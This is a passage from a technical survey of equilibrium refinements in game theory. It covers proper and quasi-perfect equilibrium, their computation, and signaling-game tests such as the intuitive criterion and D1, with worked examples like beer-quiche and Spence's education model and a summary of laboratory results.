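4. As ε goes to zero, the probability of a vanishes. The limiting strategies therefore use only moves that begin optimal continuations against the others' trembles, as quasi-perfect equilibrium requires. The beliefs calculated from bᵏ have a limit, at least along a subsequence, and the strategies are still optimal given those limiting beliefs, so the equilibrium is sequential.

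The argument relies mostly on step 3. If the equilibrium never reaches h, every plan that leads there has a vanishing probability, and behaviour at h depends on the ratios of these probabilities. Properness restricts those ratios.

The theorem shows that, despite the lost information Selten complained about, the table alone is enough to find behaviour that is credible even at points the players don't expect to reach. Asheim (1999) studied *proper rationalizability*, a related but weaker concept that doesn't assume the players' expectations are correct. Even so, in trees with generic payoffs where players see every earlier move, only strategies that lead to the backward-induction outcome satisfy it.

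Someone who thinks the tree matters can still object that proper equilibrium is too strict. (T, R) is credible in the original tree of G(1.5), but properness rules it out because it isn't credible in another tree with the same table. If the two trees are different games, whether (T, R) is credible in the second is irrelevant to the first. The theorem shows that a table can express backward induction, but it doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether the two trees are the same game.

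Van Damme's version of the theorem is considerably stronger than the one for sequential equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg explain that adding players who never move can make sequential equilibrium no stricter than Nash equilibrium. Suppose G(1.5) has six onlookers, one for each cell of the table, who each get 1 if play ends in their cell and 0 otherwise. In any tree with this table, (T, L) and (T, R) must lead to different outcomes, so player 2 must choose between L and R even after T. In the equilibrium (T, R), player 2 is then certain that player 1 played T, and R is as good as L. The equilibrium is therefore sequential even if player 1 chooses in two steps. Quasi-perfect equilibrium still rejects it in the two-step tree, because R is worse than L against trembles that make M much more likely than B.

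### Quasi-perfect in every tree but not proper

A quasi-perfect equilibrium of a particular game tree need not be proper. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with matching pennies on Christmas Day, a game from Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen. Player 1 secretly places a coin heads or tails up and then decides whether to give player 2 a dollar. Player 2 sees whether there is a gift and guesses which side is up, winning a dollar from player 1 if he is right. Player 1 should never give the gift, and both players should otherwise choose heads or tails with equal probability.

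Quasi-perfect equilibrium allows player 2 to guess heads whenever he receives a gift, because player 1 might be more likely to give the dollar by mistake when the coin is heads up. But if he guesses heads, a gift with heads costs her $1.50 relative to her expected equilibrium payoff, while a gift with tails costs her only $0.50. Under properness she is therefore much more likely to make the mistake with tails, so he should guess tails. The same argument applies in reverse if he plans to guess tails, so he must guess each side with probability 1/2.

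Redrawing the tree has the same effect. If player 1 decides on the gift first and the side of the coin second, quasi-perfect equilibrium also requires player 2 to guess evenly after a gift. In examples like this one, an equilibrium that isn't proper fails in some tree with the same table, and Hillas and Kohlberg conjectured in an early draft of their survey that this always happens. Hillas (1996), in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, disproved the conjecture with this table:

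| | V | Z | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The equilibrium (A, V) is not proper. When player 1 plays A, Y gives player 2 a payoff of 0 and his other strategies all give him 1, so Y must be much less likely than W or X. B gives player 1 one more than C against W and one less against Y, so she prefers B to C. Similarly, she prefers B to D because X is more likely than Y. C and D must therefore be much less likely than B. But Z gives player 2 one more than V against B and one less against C or D, so he prefers Z to V.

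This argument requires Y to be rarer than both W and X, but no tree makes quasi-perfect equilibrium imply both conditions. Suppose player 2 first decides whether to play W and, if not, chooses between X and Y. He prefers X to Y, so Y must be much rarer than X. But if he also prefers X to W, W may be even rarer than Y. Player 1 then prefers C to B, so her trembles can favour C. This makes V better than Z for player 2 and X better than W, as assumed, so these trembles support (A, V). If player 2 instead first decides whether to play X and then chooses between W and Y, the same construction works with W and X exchanged and D in place of C. Hillas shows that in every other arrangement with perfect recall, at least one of the two conditions also fails to follow.

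However, the first tree requires trembles that make W rarer than Y, while the second requires trembles that make Y rarer than W. Hillas proved that the conjecture holds if the trembles stay the same, meaning that an equilibrium is proper exactly when a single sequence of trembles makes it quasi-perfect in every tree with that table. George Mailath, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had proved a slightly weaker version by a different method.

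To show that such trembles must satisfy properness, Hillas sorts each player's strategies into tiers so that, as the trembles vanish, each tier becomes infinitely more likely than the next. He then draws a tree in which the player first decides whether to use a strategy from the top tier, then whether to use one from the second, and so on. Quasi-perfect equilibrium in this tree requires the strategies in each tier to be at least as good as all those in later tiers, so worse mistakes must be rarer.

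So whether properness follows from credibility in every tree depends on what trembles represent. If they describe how player 2 would interpret an unexpected move, and redrawing the tree shouldn't affect his interpretation, then requiring the same trembles in every tree is natural. If they are only a mathematical test, an equilibrium could reasonably pass with different trembles in different trees, and properness adds an assumption about mistakes that neither backward induction nor admissibility requires.

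### How a lottery changes the proper equilibria

The theorem covers trees with the same normal form, but invariance also covers trees whose normal forms become the same after removing strategies that match a mixture of others. Proper equilibrium fails this broader test in G(0):

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(T, R) is a proper equilibrium of this table. Let player 1 play T, M and B with probabilities 1 − ε − ε², ε² and ε, and let player 2 play L with probability ε. Player 1 gets 2 from T, 1 − ε from B and 3ε from M, so for small ε her worst strategy is M, which she also plays least often. By playing R instead of L, player 2 gains ε in expectation from the chance that player 1 plays B and loses 3ε² from the chance that she plays M, so he prefers R if ε is below 1/3. When ε is small, each inferior strategy is at most 2ε times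 as likely as any better one, so these profiles are 2ε-proper, and they converge to (T, R) as ε goes to 0.

(T, R) is no longer proper once we add the lottery N from the discussion of forward induction, which plays T with probability 3/4 and M with probability 1/4. N gives each player 2.25 against L and 1.5 against R. When player 1 expects R, N gives her 0.5 less than T and B gives her 1 less, so properness requires B to be much less likely than N. By switching from L to R, player 2 would lose 0.75 when player 1 plays N and gain only 1 when she plays B, so he prefers L.

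This agrees with the tree in which player 1 first chooses between T and continuing, and then chooses among M, B and N. In that tree, (T, R) isn't even a sequential equilibrium.

The lottery makes a difference because properness ranks whole strategies by how much payoff they lose. When player 2 plays R, choosing M instead of T lowers player 1's payoff by 2, which is more than B does, so M is rarer than B. A lottery that plays M with probability 1/4 and T otherwise loses less than B, so it is likelier than B once it has its own row in the table. More generally, a lottery that plays T with probability λ gives player 1 a payoff of 3 − λ against L and 2λ against R, which is better than B against both replies whenever λ is between 1/2 and 1. Even at λ = 0.99, where the lottery almost always plays T, player 2 gets to move only if the lottery has selected M or player 1 has made a much rarer mistake.

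Making M worse for player 1 doesn't prevent a lottery from eliminating (T, R). In G(x), the lottery is better than B against R when λ is greater than (1 − x)/(2 − x). Even if M followed by R gives her x = −100, any λ above 101/102 is enough. So for every x up to 1, some lottery eliminates (T, R). For x above 1, admissibility or splitting player 1's choice already eliminates it.

Hillas and Kohlberg mention another change that affects proper equilibria. They argue that if only one of a set of decisions can arise in a single play of the game, it shouldn't matter whether one person or two people make them. Suppose a fair toss determines the side of the coin in the Christmas game, and player 1 sees it before deciding on the gift. Properness compares her mistake after heads with her mistake after tails, so player 2 must still guess heads and tails with equal probability after a gift. But properness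 doesn't compare the mistakes of different players, so if one person decides after heads and another after tails, player 2 may always guess heads when he receives a gift.

The concepts that select single equilibria therefore satisfy different combinations of requirements:

| Concept | Excludes weakly dominated strategies | Ensures credible behaviour after surprises | Unaffected by splitting or merging moves | Unaffected by adding lotteries |
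|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selten's test applied to the table | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential equilibrium | No | Yes | No | No |
| Perfect equilibrium | No | Yes | No | No |
| Quasi-perfect equilibrium | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Proper equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Hillas and Kohlberg explain that no concept that selects single equilibria can satisfy both backward induction and full invariance, which is why Kohlberg and Mertens turned to sets of equilibria.

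### Computing the refinements

For a long time, proper equilibrium also had a practical disadvantage: its definition ranks all of a player's complete plans by payoff, and there can be too many to list. A player with 40 information sets and two moves at each has 2⁴⁰ plans, about a trillion. Kohlberg and Mertens's method of constructing a proper equilibrium requires such a ranking. Zhang and colleagues proved that even finding one player's best reply under this method is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult combinatorial problem.

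They also found a way to avoid this obstacle. Suppose a player makes three separate yes-or-no decisions, and the wrong answers lower her payoff by 1, 2 and 4. The new method ranks only the three mistakes and gives them probabilities ε, ε² and ε³. Making the first two mistakes together lowers her payoff by 3, so this combination must be rarer than the second mistake alone but more likely than the third alone. If the mistakes were independent, its probability would be close to ε³, the same as the third mistake's, but they may be correlated. Zhang and colleagues proved that some lottery over all eight plans ranks them correctly and still produces the three chosen probabilities, so nobody has to write the lottery down.

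With a more general version of this construction, they showed that computing a proper equilibrium from a tree has the same complexity as computing a Nash equilibrium. This answered a question that Miltersen and Sørensen had raised in 2008. But checking whether a given strategy profile is proper is NP-hard even for two players, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, independently found a similar way to avoid listing all the plans. They work with *sequences*, the lists of moves a player can make along a path through the tree. The player with 40 information sets has only 81 sequences, including the empty one. They assign each sequence the highest payoff that any plan containing it can achieve, and sequences with lower payoffs must be rarer. In the two-step version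 of G(1.5), when player 2 is expected to play R, continuing and then playing M gets 1.5, while continuing and then playing B gets 1. The ranking of sequences therefore rules out (T, R), as the ranking of complete plans does. Hou and colleagues proved that the two rankings lead to the same equilibria and developed two numerical methods that start from an artificial game and gradually transform it into the original.

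Because every proper equilibrium is quasi-perfect and sequential, these methods also find equilibria of those kinds, but they cannot find all of them. Searching directly for sequential equilibria is difficult for a different reason: Kreps and Wilson's definition requires a suitable sequence of trembles to exist but gives no method for finding one. Cao and Dang replaced this requirement with conditions at each information set, written as polynomial equations and inequalities. They used these to find all sequential equilibria of small games by hand and developed a numerical method that finds one in larger games.

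Equilibria are much easier to compute in two-player zero-sum games. Ganzfried's *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) lists fast algorithms for sequential, quasi-perfect and proper equilibrium, all published between 2006 and 2010, and adds one for a version of properness that treats each information set as if a separate agent controlled it. This version ranks single moves rather than complete plans and makes players allow for their own later mistakes. Its equilibria are all perfect equilibria, so in Mertens's voting game each contains a weakly dominated vote.

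In Ganzfried's example, a player can take a payoff of 1 immediately, or go in and then choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. In his construction, she goes in with probability ε/(1 + ε), and goes in and then chooses 1 with probability ε/(1 + ε)². Both probabilities go to zero as ε does, so their limits don't determine what she would do after going in. Their ratio, 1/(1 + ε), is the probability that she chooses 1 once she has gone in, and it goes to 1. An algorithm therefore has to calculate the ratio before taking the limit, for the same reason that Kreps and Wilson needed trembles to define beliefs.

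### Games with infinitely many strategies

All these definitions assume finitely many strategies. If a firm can charge any price between 0 and 1, no mixed strategy gives every price a positive probability, so trembles need a new definition. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* uses a family of trembles. For every collection of sets of actions that some strategy could give positive probability, some strategy profile close to the equilibrium must give all those sets positive probability and have a best reply that is also close to the equilibrium. In finite games, this is equivalent to applying Selten's test to the payoff table.

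Under a mild condition, the strategies in such an equilibrium are limits of strategies that are not weakly dominated, though the limits themselves may be weakly dominated. Bertrand price competition shows why this weaker form of admissibility is useful. Charging exactly the cost is weakly dominated, but it is the limit of charging prices slightly above cost, which is not weakly dominated.

The new concept is only partly invariant. Under it, actions with identical payoffs are interchangeable if players may use *finitely additive* strategies, which are lotteries whose probabilities add up correctly over finitely many separate sets but not necessarily over infinitely many. For example, a player could choose a whole number at random while giving each number a probability of zero. A counterexample shows that with ordinary probabilities, even merging duplicate actions can change which equilibria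 are perfect.

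## Cho and Kreps on implausible beliefs in signaling games

Cho and Kreps took the game tree as given and kept Kreps and Wilson's method of judging strategies by beliefs, but they thought the method allowed too many beliefs. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), they observe that when one party conveys private information to another through messages, there are typically many sequential equilibria, because the second party may hold "a wealth of beliefs" after an unexpected message.

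In a *signaling game*, chance picks the type of a *sender*, with probabilities that both players know. The sender learns her type and chooses a message, and a *receiver* responds to the message without knowing the type. For example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is sound and can offer a buyer a long warranty.

If no type sends a message in equilibrium, the receiver's belief after that message depends on the ratio of the trembles, as player 2's belief did in G(x). He may therefore believe anything about the sender's type. Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, say that consistency "imposes no restrictions" here. Sequential rationality still requires the receiver's response to be optimal for some belief. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, explain that he cannot deter a message by threatening to blow up the world, but he can still threaten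 "with beliefs", by assuming that anyone who sends it is the worst type.

### Beer and quiche

In Cho and Kreps's best-known example, the sender is surly with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. She orders beer or quiche for breakfast, and the receiver sees her order and decides whether to challenge her to a duel. A surly sender prefers beer and a weak one prefers quiche. Either type gets 1 for her preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a duel. The receiver gets 1 if he duels with a weak sender or leaves a surly one alone, and 0 otherwise.

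| | Duel | No duel |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak, quiche** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Weak, beer** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Surly, quiche** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Surly, beer** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

As Manea notes, both types order the same breakfast in every sequential equilibrium. If only weak senders ordered quiche, for instance, the receiver would duel after quiche but not after beer, and weak senders would switch to beer to get 2 instead of 1. When both types order the same breakfast, the receiver learns nothing from it, so he still thinks the sender is surly with probability 0.9 and doesn't duel.

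Suppose both types order quiche, which gives the weak sender 3 and the surly sender 2. If the receiver would duel after beer with probability d, beer would give the surly sender 3 − 2d. She therefore stays with quiche only if d is at least 1/2, and the receiver is willing to duel only if he thinks a beer drinker is weak with probability at least 1/2. Consistency allows this. If weak senders order beer by mistake with probability 18ε and surly senders with probability ε, the belief that a beer drinker is weak is

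(0.1 × 18ε) / (0.1 × 18ε + 0.9 × ε) = 2/3.

Pooling on quiche is therefore a sequential equilibrium, but it requires weak senders to be at least nine times as likely as surly ones to order beer by mistake, although only surly senders like beer.

Proper equilibrium doesn't solve this problem. If the receiver would duel after beer, ordering it costs a weak sender 3 and a surly sender only 1. But Myerson's definition compares complete plans, made before the sender knows her type. The expected costs are then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the weak sender's mistake must be much more likely, and the receiver is right to duel. (Adding a lottery to the table reverses this, as it did in G(0).)

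### Equilibrium dominance

Assuming that nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy doesn't exclude the belief, because quiche doesn't strictly dominate beer for the weak sender, who would rather have beer without a duel (2) than quiche with one (1). Milchtaich describes a 1985 proposal by Andrew McLennan that develops this idea by favoring explanations of a surprise that involve the fewest strictly dominated moves. Such a rule removes (T, R) in G(x), because T strictly dominates B.

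Cho and Kreps instead compare the most each type could get from a message with what she gets in the equilibrium. When both types order quiche, the weak sender gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, so beer is *equilibrium-dominated* for her. The surly sender gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. The receiver should therefore conclude that a sender who orders beer is surly and leave her alone. But then the surly sender would switch to beer, so Cho and Kreps reject the equilibrium.

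Cho and Kreps imagined a speech in which a surly sender, as she orders beer, points out that a weak sender would have had no reason to order one.

Pooling on beer passes the same test. Only the weak sender could gain by switching to quiche, since she gets 2 from beer and could get 3, while the surly sender already gets 3 and could get at most 2. The receiver should therefore infer from quiche that the sender is weak, and duel. The weak sender would then get only 1 from quiche, so she keeps drinking beer.

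Milchtaich's own rule requires a response to be optimal under every consistent belief. It would rule out both equilibria, since neither dueling nor refraining is optimal for every belief about which type chose an unexpected breakfast. He suggests that restricting beliefs may be especially useful when his rule is applied to signaling games.

Manea shows that repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leads to the same conclusion without assuming that players expect a particular equilibrium. A lottery that picks beer for both types with probability 0.1 and quiche for both otherwise strictly dominates the plan to order beer if weak and quiche if surly. Both lead to beer with probability 0.1, so the risk of a duel is the same, but only the lottery ever gives the sender her favorite breakfast. In each remaining plan that includes beer, surly senders order it, so a beer drinker is surly with probability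 at least 0.9 and dueling after beer is weakly dominated. Once dueling after beer is deleted, surly senders order beer. Quiche then reveals weakness and leads to a duel, so weak senders order beer too.

The general test is the *intuitive criterion*. For a given equilibrium and a message that nobody sends in it:

1. Find all the responses that would be optimal for the receiver under some belief about the sender's type.
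2. Exclude every type that would get less from the message than in equilibrium, even after the best of these responses for her.
3. Find the responses that are optimal under some belief that gives the excluded types zero probability.
4. Reject the equilibrium if some remaining type would gain from the message even after the worst of those responses for her.

The first step matters because a sender might otherwise hope for absurd responses. In Manea's example, the receiver could also pay the sender a million dollars. Both types could then gain from choosing beer, but no belief would make the payment optimal for the receiver. One can also repeat the procedure, since excluding types reduces the set of reasonable responses, which may exclude further types.

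### Stronger tests

The intuitive criterion excludes a type only if she couldn't possibly gain by deviating. Banks and Sobel's *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1987) introduced *divine equilibrium*, which also considers which types are more eager to deviate. The following table lists the tests from weakest to strongest. Responses must be optimal under some belief, and a response is *acceptable* to a type if it gives her at least her equilibrium payoff.

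| Test | Condition on type t | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Intuitive criterion** | No response is acceptable to t | Give t zero probability |
| **Divinity** | One other type gains from every response acceptable to t | Not raise t's probability relative to the other type's |
| **D1** | Same as for divinity | Give t zero probability |
| **D2** | Every response acceptable to t benefits some other type, not always the same one | Give t zero probability |
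| **Universal divinity** | Same as for D2, applied repeatedly | Give t zero probability |
| **Never a weak best response (NWBR)** | Every response that leaves t exactly indifferent benefits some other type | Give t zero probability |

Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, give a small game that separates the first tests. High and low types are equally likely. Either can choose Out, which gives everyone 0, or In, which leads to these payoffs:

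| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| **Low** | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

In one sequential equilibrium, both types choose Out because the receiver would respond to In with Down. Down is optimal if he thinks the probability of a high type is at most 1/3. The intuitive criterion allows this belief, since both types would gain from In if he played Up. If he plays Up with probability u, In gives the high type 4u − 2 and the low type 4u − 3. The low type is willing to choose In only if u is at least 3/4, and the high type gains from In whenever u exceeds 1/2. The high type therefore gains in every case where the low type is willing to choose In, so D1 requires the receiver to believe that In comes from the high type. He then plays Up, and the equilibrium fails.

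Divinity requires only that the probability of the high type not fall below 1/2. Since 1/2 is above 1/3, divinity also rules out the equilibrium. If only a quarter of senders were high types, however, the receiver could keep the probability at 1/4 and play Down. The equilibrium would then be divine but would still fail D1.

D2 is useful when different types gain from different responses. In Clark and Fudenberg, in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, a firm knows its quality and decides whether to hire a worker, who then chooses how hard to work. Not hiring gives both sides 0. Hiring pays the firm and the worker:

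| | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 16, 2 | 1, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **Medium quality** | 8, 0 | 6, 1 | −4, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 4, −1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |

No firm hires if the worker would assume that any firm that hired was low-quality and would make little effort. If the worker instead chose high effort with probability 1/4 and low effort otherwise, low- and high-quality firms would gain from hiring, but medium-quality firms would lose. If the worker chose medium effort with probability 0.6 and low effort otherwise, low- and medium-quality firms would gain, but high-quality firms would lose. Neither medium- nor high-quality firms gain in both cases, so D1 doesn't exclude the low-quality firm. D2 does, because whenever a low-quality firm is willing to hire, at least one of the other types gains. A worker who rules out low quality never chooses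 low effort, so every firm hires.

NWBR can eliminate an equilibrium for an odd reason. In a game adapted from Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, both types get 3 in equilibrium, and an unexpected message leads to:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 1, 6 | 5, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Type 2** | 4, 0 | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |

The receiver's best response is a₃ if the probability of type 1 is below 1/4, a₂ if it is between 1/4 and 2/5, and a₁ if it is higher. Only type 2 gains from a₁, and only type 1 gains from some mixtures of a₂ and a₃, so D2 excludes neither. But type 2 is indifferent only when the receiver plays a₂ with probability 3/4 and a₃ otherwise, and type 1 then gets 4, so NWBR excludes type 2. The receiver is then certain that he faces type 1 and plays a₁, which gives type 1 a payoff of only 1 but gives type 2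 a payoff of 4. The equilibrium therefore fails because type 2 would deviate, even though the receiver has just ruled out type 2. Cho and Sobel find this feature of the test particularly unattractive.

An outcome is stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense if it comes from a set of equilibria such that every slightly perturbed version of the game has an equilibrium close to the set. In generic finite signaling games, a stable outcome exists, and every stable outcome passes all the tests in the table. So an equilibrium that fails any of the tests has an unstable outcome, which gives even NWBR some justification.

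Passing the tests doesn't guarantee stability, though. In another of Banks and colleagues' games, both types get 2 in equilibrium, and the receiver may respond to an unexpected message in one of three ways. The middle response gives both types 3, and the other two give each of them at most 1. NWBR excludes neither type, so the receiver can hold an extreme belief that deters both. But the middle response is best whenever the probability of type 1 is between 1/3 and 2/3, so if trembles put it at 1/2, both types want to deviate. The equilibrium could survive if just enough senders of one type deviated to move the belief to 1/3 or 2/3, where the receiver could mix responses. Moving it up to 2/3 requires type 1 to deviate, but the mixtures that preserve the equilibrium there leave only type 2 willing. Moving it down to 1/3 requires type 2 to deviate, but there only type 1 is willing.

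Such complications disappear in many economic models. Cho and Sobel call a signaling game *monotonic* if all types rank the receiver's optimal responses, including mixed ones, the same way. In the education model, for example, every worker wants a higher wage. D1, universal divinity and NWBR are equivalent in monotonic games, and in generic finite ones they select exactly the stable outcomes. Economists can then find those outcomes with D1, which involves only beliefs and payoffs, without checking every perturbation.

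### Education as a signal

Michael Spence's 1973 model of education was an early and influential application of signaling. In the version in Zeng's *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025), a worker's productivity is 1 or 2, and competing firms pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect. Education doesn't make workers more productive. An amount m of education costs a low-productivity worker m and a high-productivity worker m/2.

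There are many sequential equilibria. In some, only high-productivity workers get education, in any amount from 1 to 2. If the amount is 1.6, their payoff is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. They don't get less education because firms would assume that anyone who did had low productivity. The intuitive criterion rejects this belief. A low-productivity worker's payoff is 1 without education and at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 with 1.2 units of it, so a worker who gets 1.2 units must have high productivity. Firms would pay her 2, and her payoff would rise from 1.2 to 1.4.

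The same argument works for any amount of education above 1. At exactly 1, a low-productivity worker is indifferent between staying uneducated and imitating the high-productivity workers. This is the least education that separates the types, and economists call the result the *Riley outcome*, after John Riley. High-productivity workers get 1.5 and low-productivity workers get 1.

The criterion also eliminates pooling. Let p be the share of low-productivity workers. If nobody gets education, everyone earns the average productivity, 2 − p, which is 1.9 when p = 0.1. A worker who acquired 0.15 units of education could get at most 1.85 if her productivity were low, but 1.925 if it were high. Only a high-productivity worker could gain from this, so firms should pay her 2, and high-productivity workers deviate. For every p, some amount of education eliminates pooling in this way, so the intuitive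 criterion selects only the Riley outcome.

With three types, the intuitive criterion is often too weak. Zeng uses productivities of 1, 2 and 3, with shares of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, and m units of education cost a worker m divided by her productivity. In one equilibrium the lower two types get no education and earn their average productivity, about 1.36, while the top type acquires 3.27 units and nets 1.91. Suppose a worker deviates to 1 unit. The lowest type would net 2 if firms took her for the top type, so the criterion doesn't exclude her, and firms may attribute the deviation to her and offer a wage of 1. Under D1, firms must attribute it to the type who would deviate for the lowest wage. That is the middle type, who needs 1.86, compared with 2.24 for the top type and 2.36 for the lowest. Firms therefore pay 2, which leaves the middle type with 1.5 and breaks the equilibrium. Only the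 Riley outcome survives D1, with payoffs of 1, 1.5 and 2 for the three types.

The rules of the game affect how strong a test one needs. Kreps and Sobel show that the intuitive criterion can be enough with any finite number of types if the sender proposes a complete deal, including the price, and the receiver can only accept or reject it. A sender can then adjust both the signal and the price to distinguish herself from the type just below.

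The connection to stability is less direct in Spence's model, because workers can choose from infinitely many levels of education and Kohlberg and Mertens's theorem covers only finite games. *The never-a-weak-best-response test in infinite signaling games* shows that, in a class of infinite games, some equilibrium passes NWBR and the weaker tests.

### What if the reasoning continues?

Joseph Stiglitz objected that Cho and Kreps's argument stops too early. If the receiver expects surly senders to order beer, quiche becomes a sign of weakness, so weak senders should also reconsider ordering quiche.

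In beer and quiche, carrying the reasoning further still rules out the equilibrium in which everyone orders quiche. Once surly senders switch to beer, the receiver duels anyone who orders quiche, so weak senders get 1 from quiche and prefer beer, which gives them 2. Everyone then orders beer, so the receiver still thinks the sender is surly with probability 0.9 and doesn't duel. Surly senders get 3, as they hoped.

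In the education model, following the reasoning further undermines the argument. When p = 0.1, high-productivity workers acquire 0.15 units of education so that firms will recognise them. Firms then realise that workers without education have low productivity and pay them 1. Those workers would rather acquire 0.15 too, so the wage for that amount falls to 1.9. High-productivity workers now keep only 1.825, less than the 1.9 they would have had without deviating.

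Cho and Kreps discussed the objection in their paper, and Zeng quotes their admission that the criterion is "not completely intuitive". Kreps and Sobel explain that it treats the equilibrium as a status quo whose payoffs the players can have if they want them, and a deviation as a reasoned attempt to do better. But an equilibrium that is about to collapse can't guarantee anyone its payoffs. In the education model, the test excludes low-productivity workers as possible deviators because they get 1.9 in equilibrium, but firms won't pay that wage once the other workers have left.

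The consequences are most striking when low-productivity workers are rare. If one worker in a million has low productivity, the others still spend 0.5 each on education to distinguish themselves from her and keep 1.5, whereas everyone gets 2 if there are no such workers. Kreps and Sobel call this perhaps the least appealing feature of the results. In their used-car example, owners of good cars must offer long warranties even if 99% of cars are good. With Zeng's three types, everyone does worse in the Riley outcome than in pooling without education, which would give each type 2.1.

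Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, argued that tests like Cho and Kreps's have problematic logical foundations. They proposed *undefeated equilibrium*, in which the receiver interprets an unexpected message, where possible, as an attempt to move to another equilibrium that the types who send it prefer. He thus interprets every message within a single equilibrium.

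In the Riley outcome with p = 0.1, nobody acquires an education level of 0.05. In another equilibrium everybody does, and the low and high types get 1.85 and 1.875 instead of 1 and 1.5. Firms should therefore interpret 0.05 as a move to that equilibrium, which rules out the Riley outcome. When p is above 1/2, the same argument can rule out pooling without education instead. Such pooling gives high-productivity workers less than 1.5, so they would rather acquire 1 and move to the Riley outcome. The prediction thus depends on how common low productivity is, as it seems it should.

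Undefeated equilibrium often leaves several outcomes, so Zeng developed a test that selects one in games like Spence's. It selects the outcome that is best for the highest type, with ties decided by the next highest. In the three-type example, the middle and top types both choose an education level of about 1.69 and get payoffs of 1.85 and 2.13. The middle type would prefer that all three types pool without education, which gives her 2.1, but the top type wouldn't. Once the top type leaves that pool, a worker without education earns only 1.36, so the middle type gets educated too. Outside this class of games, Zeng's test may select no outcome or more than one.

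Other economists have tried to keep only the sound part of the reasoning. Eső and Schummer (2008), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, consider deviations that benefit exactly one set of types, whatever the receiver believes about which member of the set he faces. Only the Riley outcome survives in monotonic games, which gives D1's selection a different justification. Cai, Riley and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, let groups of similar types deviate together, which they say avoids selecting separation where it makes no sense. *The epistemic spirit of divinity* (2022) points out that a type who seems eager to send one unexpected message might have preferred a different one, and accounting for this leads to a weaker concept than divine equilibrium.

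None of the belief tests helps rule out equilibria when messages don't directly affect payoffs. Kreps and Sobel explain that a receiver can always respond to an unexpected message exactly as they would to one that somebody sends in equilibrium. The types who send the equilibrium message would then be no worse off sending the unexpected one, so the tests can't exclude them as its possible senders.

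### Signaling games in the laboratory

Banks, Camerer and Porter tested whether people choose the more refined equilibria. They used six games, each with two equilibria that separated one refinement from the next, and a third message that belonged to neither equilibrium. In each of 13 sessions, six people played several games, usually for ten periods each, with new anonymous partners every period. Half were senders and half were receivers. They earned 25 cents per point, less $5, or about $20 on average. The results for the last five periods were:

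| Game | More refined equilibrium | Less refined equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential vs. Nash** | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| **Intuitive vs. sequential** | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| **Divine vs. intuitive** | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| **Universally divine vs. divine** | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| **NWBR vs. universally divine** | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| **Stable vs. NWBR** | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The intuitive criterion predicted play well in the game designed to test it. In one 20-period session, every outcome in the last ten periods was the intuitive equilibrium. But the results don't show that people apply refinements up to divinity and no further. In the third game, both equilibria satisfy the intuitive criterion, yet together they accounted for only 53% of outcomes. The more refined equilibrium is stable in all six games, and its frequency ranged from 20% to 73%.

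Senders caused most of the departures. In every equilibrium of these six games both types send the same message, but in the intuitive-criterion game 90% of one type and only 50% of the other sent the intuitive message. Each type tended to choose the message of the equilibrium that paid her more. Receivers rarely chose dominated actions and usually responded well to the senders they actually faced. Banks and colleagues also looked at simple rules, such as maximizing one's worst possible payoff or treating all responses as equally likely. No single rule explained the choices, but when several rules led to the same message, senders usually chose it.

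Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt had found a similar dependence on type in their early test of beer and quiche. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), they then changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. These changes affected how play adjusted over time, and some made the less refined equilibrium more frequent, including in games where only one of the two equilibria satisfied equilibrium dominance.

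Brandts and Holt's explanation was that players form beliefs from what they see early on. If inexperienced weak senders happen to order beer more often than surly ones, receivers learn to duel after beer, and this can teach surly senders to avoid it. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* fitted a broader learning model to signaling experiments. This model was better at predicting how quickly players switched strategies, whereas Brandts and Holt's process predicted only the direction of the switches.

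The experiments undermine the claim that equilibrium dominance describes how people reason about an unexpected move. They don't show whether people with much more experience would learn to behave as if they reasoned that way.

### What receivers learn from experience

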